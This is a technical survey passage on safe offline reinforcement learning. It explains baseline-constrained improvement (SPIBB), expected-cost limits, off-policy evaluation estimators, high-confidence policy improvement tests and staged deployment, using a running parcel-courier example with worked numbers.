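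To decide how many trajectories to keep, the procedure draws 200 at random from the log and labels each one as within or over a cost budget. It tests the top 15% of the log first, then larger shares until one fails, and keeps the last share that passed. With the usual settings, a share passes if the test rejects, at the 10% level, the hypothesis that more than a quarter of its trajectories are over budget. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%, so if the log is large, that share passes only if at most four of them are over budget.

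The probability of certifying a selection that breaks the 25% limit is then at most 10%. This bound applies to all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. In repeated tests on one robot, Ant, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

The certificate covers only the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the cost budget. Across 15 simulated tasks, the policies' average cost was within budget in 12, but the procedure issued a certificate in only four. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were over budget, yet the policy's cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. On two other tasks, even a policy trained only on trajectories within budget exceeded the budget. The comparisons came from the benchmark's cost function, so these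 experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

Haroon and Fleming select whole trajectories because avoiding a hazard often takes several actions in a row. When they instead gave more weight to individual low-cost transitions, some of the resulting policies were very unsafe even though the costs were exact. One had a cost of 235 on a task with a budget of 20.

A company should estimate SPIBB's transition probabilities from the full log, not from trajectories selected in this way. If porch deliveries cause damage 10% of the time and the selection keeps mostly undamaged parcels, the porch will look safer than it is. The selected trajectories could still supply a more careful baseline to imitate, though SPIBB's proof would then have the same gap as with a shielded baseline.

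### Limits on expected cost

Most methods for safe offline RL put a fixed limit κ on the expected total cost:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual form, which limits both the expected cost and the distance from the policy that produced the log, and contrasts it with requiring every state to be safe. A limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. If the limit κ is 5, a policy can have a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 trajectories and a cost of 500 in the other.

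A common approach is to replace the limit with a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and train on the reward

r − λ · ( c − (1 − γ)κ )

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 5, the allowance is 0.05 per step. If λ = 2, a step with reward 0.3 counts as −1.6 if its cost is 1 and as 0.4 if its cost is 0. Training raises λ if the policy is over the limit and lowers it otherwise.

Checking whether the policy exceeds the limit requires off-policy evaluation, which is unreliable on small logs. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a main reason the learned policies are often unsafe or too cautious. Satija and colleagues found in their grid experiments that an earlier method of this kind often failed on small logs under every setting they tried.

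*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate evaluation step by choosing λ from a few fixed values. Its algorithm, O3SRL, gives higher probability to values under which the current policy's penalised return appears low. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, these are high values of λ. After every ten training steps of TD3+BC, O3SRL updates these probabilities and draws a new λ.

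The theorem shows that the average of all the policies approaches the best trade-off between reward and cost, up to the error of the offline RL algorithm. It assumes that each round produces a nearly optimal policy and an unbiased estimate of its value. The experiments used short training rounds and kept only the last policy, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit of 5 on all eight robot tasks. Among the methods within the limit on each task, it had the highest reward on two tasks and the second highest on five. But each average covers only three training runs. On the DroneRun task, the mean cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, one policy must have had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two almost none, so a company that trained only once could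 have received the policy that broke the limit.

### Requiring both performance and safety

Suppose a company has two proved guarantees, one for performance that fails with probability at most 0.05 and one for safety that fails with probability at most 0.10. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 0.85, even if they use the same log. The company must also state which policy each guarantee refers to.

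With a shield, any performance guarantee refers to the shielded baseline. For a comparison with current practice, the company has to add the return that shielding gives up:

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ − [ ρ(π_b) − ρ(shielded π_b) ]

If the couriers' return is 0.60, the shielded baseline's is 0.52 and ζ is 0.02, the new policy could have a return as low as 0.50. That is 0.10 below current practice, but it still meets the guarantee, which allows a loss of 0.02 relative to the shielded baseline. The bracketed difference is negative if removing dangerous actions raises the return. The company must estimate this difference from the log either way, and any error in the estimate adds to the uncertainty.

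Sometimes no policy can satisfy both requirements. If couriers deliver many parcels only because they leave them on porches, a strict limit on damage will lower the delivery rate. The company then has to decide how much return to give up. S-OPT always has a solution because the baseline meets its own standard, but for the same reason it can't guarantee less damage than the baseline causes.

Satija and colleagues also describe how to check a fixed limit. Suppose the log shows that the baseline damages at most 5.5% of parcels, the estimated model predicts 3 percentage points less damage under the new policy, and the error in that difference is at most 1 point. The new policy then damages at most 3.5% of parcels, so the company can guarantee a limit of 4%. For a limit of 3%, the algorithm should report that it found no solution. With the bounds available for SPIBB, the error term on an ordinary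 log is usually far larger than 1 point, so this check would rarely approve any change.

A company should apply the shield before the improvement step, because deleting dangerous actions after running SPIBB changes the policy for which it computed ζ. It should also report the damage rate separately from the return, because more deliveries can raise the return even when damage increases.

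## Testing the policy before deployment and repeating the process

On a log of ordinary size, SPIBB's bound usually allows a loss larger than any that could occur. The courier company therefore needs a separate estimate of a policy's return before deploying it. *Off-policy evaluation* computes this estimate from data that another policy produced.

### Reweighting the logged returns

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. The weight of a trajectory is a product of probability ratios over its steps, and the estimate is an average of weighted returns:

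w = Π π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

estimated ρ(π) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ

where Gᵢ is the return of trajectory i and n is the number of trajectories. If the new policy doubles the probability of an evening call from 0.05 to 0.10, a parcel with one such call counts twice. The estimate is correct on average and needs no model of the environment, provided that the baseline probabilities are right and the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes.

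The main weakness of importance sampling is variance. In the four-action state, Πb-SPIBB raises the probability of action 3 from 0.3 to 0.7, a ratio of 2.33. A trajectory with twenty such steps has a weight of about 23 million. Most trajectories have a weight of zero, because the baseline takes action 2 in 40% of visits and the new policy never does. Only about one in 27,000 twenty-step trajectories (0.6²⁰) avoids action 2. A log of 10,000 trajectories would probably contain none of them, and the estimated return would then be zero.

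*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which lowers the variance but introduces some bias. Another version weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this version's variance as still too high for the method to be effective, which led researchers to add estimated values.

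### Using estimated values

*Fitted Q evaluation* keeps the new policy fixed and fits Q to the log repeatedly. In the form that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give, each round finds the function Q that minimises

Σ over the log of [ Q(s, a) − r − γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q_old(s′, a′) ]²

where Q_old is the result of the previous round. The estimated return is the average of Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) over starting states. There are no ratios to multiply, so long trajectories cause less trouble. The weakness is extrapolation error. With a table of Q values, the method gives the policy's return in the estimated model, so on the training data it would repeat the false estimate from the two lucky evening calls. New records correct that estimate only if they include more evening calls.

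A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the estimated values and uses the ratios to correct them. It works backwards through each trajectory:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t) ] · [ r_t + γ · D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

D is zero after the last step, V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ under the new policy, and the estimated return is the average of D at the first step. The ratio now multiplies only the prediction error. If Q̂ is 0.6 and the observed return is 0.7, a ratio of 2.33 gives a correction of 0.23, whereas importance sampling would multiply the whole return, giving 1.63. *PERRY* (2025) explains that such estimators have favourable guarantees when either the ratios or the value model is inaccurate. These guarantees do not hold if both are inaccurate, and over many steps the ratios can still make the corrections very noisy. In the gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, the doubly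 robust version of HCPI behaved much like two versions with ordinary importance sampling.

*Marginalised* estimators replace the product of ratios with a single ratio for each state-action pair:

estimated ρ(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · average over the log of w(s, a) · r

Here w(s, a) is the pair's share of the new policy's discounted visits divided by its share of the log. If all twenty steps took place in the same four-action state, a record of action 3 would have a weight of 2.33 instead of 23 million. But the company has to estimate w, because nobody has observed how often the new policy would visit each pair. The estimate is undefined for any pair that the new policy visits but the logging policy never reaches.

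### Choosing an estimator

Both fitted Q evaluation and marginalised estimators have settings of their own. In ordinary machine learning, one would compare settings by their prediction error on held-out data. For Q functions, the obvious version of this check can choose the wrong one. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write the average squared error on held-out transitions as

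(average squared violation of the Bellman equation) + (average variance of r + γ · V(s′))

The second term depends on the candidate Q function, so a candidate can lower its error by giving all next states similar values. Suppose a parcel kept in the van is equally likely to reach an evening state where delivery is certain or one where it is impossible. The true values of these states are 1 and 0, so with γ = 0.9 keeping the parcel is worth 0.45. The squared errors of the true Q function add up to 0.20 per parcel. For a candidate that values the two evening states at 0.8 and 0.2, they add up to only 0.11, so the check ranks this candidate above the true Q function.

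van der Laan and colleagues avoid squaring the error. For each pair of candidates Qᵢ and Qⱼ, they compute

| average of [ Qᵢ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a) ] · [ Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ · Vᵢ(s′) ] | − penalty

and choose the Qᵢ whose worst score against any other candidate is lowest. If Qⱼ is close to the truth, the first bracket is close to the error of Qᵢ, so the score concentrates on the places where Qᵢ is wrong. In the parcel example, the wrong candidate scores 0.04 per parcel and the true one scores 0, before a penalty that is the same for both.

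The guarantee for this basic version requires an extra condition on the Bellman equation under the log's distribution. A second version drops the condition but requires estimated visit ratios. In experiments on Hopper and on DeepOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, the basic version was competitive with LSTD-Tournament, an earlier method from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and often more accurate on Hopper. The guarantee compares the chosen Q function with the best candidate, so if all the candidates overestimate the value of the evening call, the chosen one will too.

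### High-confidence policy improvement

A single estimated return comes with no failure probability. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore compute a lower bound on the return, building on their earlier paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Their method, HCPI, works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
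2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, choosing the highest estimated return among policies that are likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, and otherwise keep the baseline.

The method tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data can raise the probability of approving a bad policy to as much as 2δ.

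Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and offer three ways to compute the bound. The most rigorous one first cuts every weighted return wᵢ · Gᵢ off at a limit c. This can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid:

lower bound = mean − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s · √( 2 · ln(2/δ) / n )

The mean and the standard deviation s are calculated after cutting the values off at c, which is chosen using a small part of the test data. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, c = 10 and s = 1, the bound is 0.17 below the mean. A t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, subtracts only about 0.05. The third option estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data 2,000 times.

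Thomas and colleagues tested the rigorous bound, the t-test and resampling on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. In 100,000 trials with a permitted error rate of 5%, the rigorous bound never failed. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% with few samples and approached it with many, while the error rate of resampling stayed near 5% throughout. Neither the t-test nor resampling has a guarantee on finite data.

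In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, HCPI with the rigorous bound improved the policy with 900 trajectories. Resampling needed the least data, and when applied repeatedly it could improve the policy with as few as 50 trajectories. Across all variants, HCPI wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car, and never in a small gridworld or a digital marketing problem. The marketing results cover only 10 trials, too few to measure an error rate near 5%.

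The required level in these experiments was an estimate of the baseline's return. If that estimate is 0.02 too low by chance, a policy up to 0.02 worse than the baseline can count as acceptable. The company can avoid this by testing the gain directly. The average of (wᵢ − 1) · Gᵢ estimates ρ(π) − ρ(π_b), and the new policy passes if the lower bound on that average is above zero.

### Testing a SPIBB policy

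The test in step 3 does not depend on how the company trained the candidate, because the policy is fixed before the test and the test trajectories were not used in training. It limits the probability of deploying a worse policy to its own δ, even if SPIBB's threshold was too low, the pseudo-counts were misleading or a neural network ranked the actions badly. The test still assumes that the environment stays the same and that the baseline probabilities are correct.

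SPIBB's constraint makes a policy more likely to pass, although it doesn't lower that δ. It prevents changes based on only a few records, and it keeps the weights smaller. In the four-action state, the average squared weight per step is 1.9 for Πb-SPIBB and 10 for a policy that always takes action 1. Suppose the baseline delivers 60% of parcels, and a new policy delivers 65% and makes three decisions per parcel in states like this one. The SPIBB policy would need roughly 4,600 test parcels to have an even chance of passing a t-test at δ = 0.05. A policy with the same delivery rate that always took action 1 would need about 700,000.

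The number of changed decisions matters even more. Testing the SPIBB policy takes about 900 parcels with one changed decision per parcel and about 510,000 with ten. Decisions where the new policy keeps all the baseline's probabilities have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the variance. A company can therefore make a policy easier to test by changing it in fewer states, starting with those where it expects the largest gains.

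The test also takes data away from training. A pair with 12 records in the log keeps about six after an even split, below a threshold of 10, so SPIBB copies the baseline there. With HCPI's split, the same pair keeps two or three, and a pair needs about 50 records in the log to keep 10 for training. The company should split by trajectory, since records of the same parcel are not independent. If it retrains on the full log after a successful test, the test result doesn't apply to the new policy.

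Scholl and colleagues left HCPI out of their experiments because earlier comparisons had found it uncompetitive. Those comparisons evaluated HCPI as a complete training method. Laroche and colleagues' version also tested 11 mixtures on the same held-out data and accepted a δ of 0.9 for each bound, so its results are weak evidence about a single strict test and are not a reason to skip one after SPIBB.

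### Tuning without the environment

Most published scores in offline RL depend on some access to the environment. Laroche and colleagues state in their reproducibility checklist that they used the whole dataset for training, had no validation set and tested in the true environment. That is a sound way to measure an algorithm, but a company that picks its threshold using only logged data can't expect the same score.

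In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that many papers train a set of policies and report the best one after an undisclosed number of trials. They propose defining a method as an algorithm with a fixed range for each setting, and reporting its performance for each number of trial episodes. Their procedure trains 20 policies with random settings, draws eight of them and uses a selection algorithm to choose which one to try in each episode. After each trial, the procedure records the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. For a company that can't run trials, the relevant score is the one after zero trials, which measures how well a policy performs when its settings are chosen blindly.

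A company can use its training data to make a better choice than a blind one. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, compares policies by the average value that their own critics assign at the end of training. This takes no extra data, but it favors policies whose critics overestimate their value, such as a policy based on two evening calls that happened to go well.

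HCPI uses cross-validation instead. It mixes the new policy with the baseline, α · π + (1 − α) · π_b, and selects the α that does best on parts of the training set left out of the search. With α = 0.5, an action with a baseline probability of 0.4 ends up with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Selecting α this way reduced the data that HCPI needed in Mountain Car from 900 trajectories to 400. The company could choose SPIBB's threshold in the same way. The lowest threshold always looks best on the data used for training, but a policy that relies on records with high rewards by chance loses its advantage on left-out data. The final test set must not be used for this choice.

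In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) present SOReL, an algorithm that trains a policy across an ensemble of learned models. It predicts the policy's return as the median over simulated rollouts and uses the spread as a measure of reliability. They first tune the models using a measure of how far the ensemble's predictions are from the true dynamics, then tune the policy's training using the predicted return. A second algorithm, TOReL, applies the same idea to other offline methods.

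On simulated robots, SOReL's average error in predicting returns was less than a quarter of fitted Q evaluation's. TOReL matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation, and it was competitive with a method that tries policies in the environment. These results are promising for tuning, but neither method replaces a held-out test, because all the models in an ensemble can make the same error.

### Releasing the policy in stages

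When the new policy changes many decisions per parcel, testing it on a log may take more data than the company will ever have. A small live trial needs far less data because the new policy makes the decisions itself, so every parcel has a weight of 1. In the example with delivery rates of 60% and 65%, about 250 live parcels give a 50% chance of confirming the improvement, compared with 510,000 logged parcels when the policy changes ten decisions. If the new policy were 10 percentage points worse than the baseline, about 25 fewer of those 250 parcels would be delivered.

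The company should assign parcels to the two policies at random, run both over the same weeks, and decide in advance how often to look at the results. Stopping at the first favourable day raises the error rate well above δ, while dividing δ by the number of planned looks keeps the total error rate within δ. For treatments that can kill a patient, even a small trial may be unacceptable without other evidence of safety.

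Recent work studies how best to use a limited number of live interactions. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a set of policies trained offline and a fixed number of interactions, each of which can be used to evaluate a policy or train it further. The goal is to find the best combination of starting policy and amount of extra training. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extrapolates each policy's recent progress linearly and uses bounds on these forecasts to decide which policy to continue with. It reports that this makes better use of the interactions than committing to one policy or dividing them equally.

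The stated goal in the first of these papers covers only the final policy's return. It doesn't limit how badly a policy may perform during the trial, so a company that wants to avoid doing worse than its baseline would have to add a limit, for example by allowing only policies that have passed the offline test.

### Repeating the process

Each released policy produces a new log, which the company can use to train the next policy. The overall guarantee weakens with each round. If each new policy has a probability of at most 0.05 of being more than ζ worse than the previous one, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of at least one such failure in ten rounds is at most 0.5. Even if no round fails, the tenth policy may be up to 10ζ worse than the original baseline.

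Thomas and colleagues originally gave the total failure probability over k rounds of HCPI as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. If the rounds were independent, the total would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 0.40 for ten rounds at δ = 0.05. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether this smaller total still holds. To keep the total at or below 0.05 over ten rounds, the company can run each test at δ = 0.005. With a t-test, this takes about 2.5 times as much test data per round as testing at 0.05.

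A simpler way to stop losses from accumulating is to compare every new policy with the original baseline. Daedalus, the repeated version of HCPI, keeps the required level fixed at the estimated return of the first policy. After each approved change, it also discards the old test data, because the result of that test influenced which policy collected the next log. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps the old data to get larger test sets, although its guarantee is strict only until the first change of policy. They used it in their experiments, and in Mountain Car it reached an average return of 0.7 to 0.86 after 200 trajectories with the t-test or resampling, compared with about 0.6 for a single round on a log of that size. Better policies collect more data about good behaviour, which makes the next improvement easier to confirm.

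The contents of the next log also depend on which version of SPIBB the company used. Πb-SPIBB keeps collecting records of rare actions, while Π≤b-SPIBB may drop them, as it drops action 4 in the four-action state. The new baseline then never takes that action, so in later rounds neither version of SPIBB can reintroduce it while its count is below the threshold.

Πb-SPIBB can lose actions too. It moved all the probability of action 2 to action 3, so the new log has no records of action 2. If the company trains only on that log, action 2 counts as rare and permanently keeps its new baseline probability of zero. Pooling the logs preserves the 60 old records of action 2, but the pooled data come from two policies, a case SPIBB's proof does not cover. The company could instead let the original baseline handle a small random share of parcels, which keeps every action of that baseline in the data.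 With a share of 5% and an improvement of 0.04, this lowers the average return by 0.002.

### Evidence from real use

The published tests of SPIBB described so far, from the first gridworld to the shielded version of Galesloot and colleagues, took place in simulators. Satija and colleagues used hospital records to estimate patient survival under their policies, but no patients were treated with those policies. The marketing study of Thomas and colleagues used real data from a Fortune 20 company but evaluated the resulting policies in simulated rollouts, not on live customers. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* concerns real robots, but its uncertainty penalty gives no guarantee relative to a baseline.

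None of these studies documents a live deployment of SPIBB or HCPI. Companies may well have used such methods and published the results elsewhere or not at all. But the failure rates quoted for these algorithms come from simulators, where the recorded state was usually complete, the environment did not change and researchers could repeat the experiment thousands of times.
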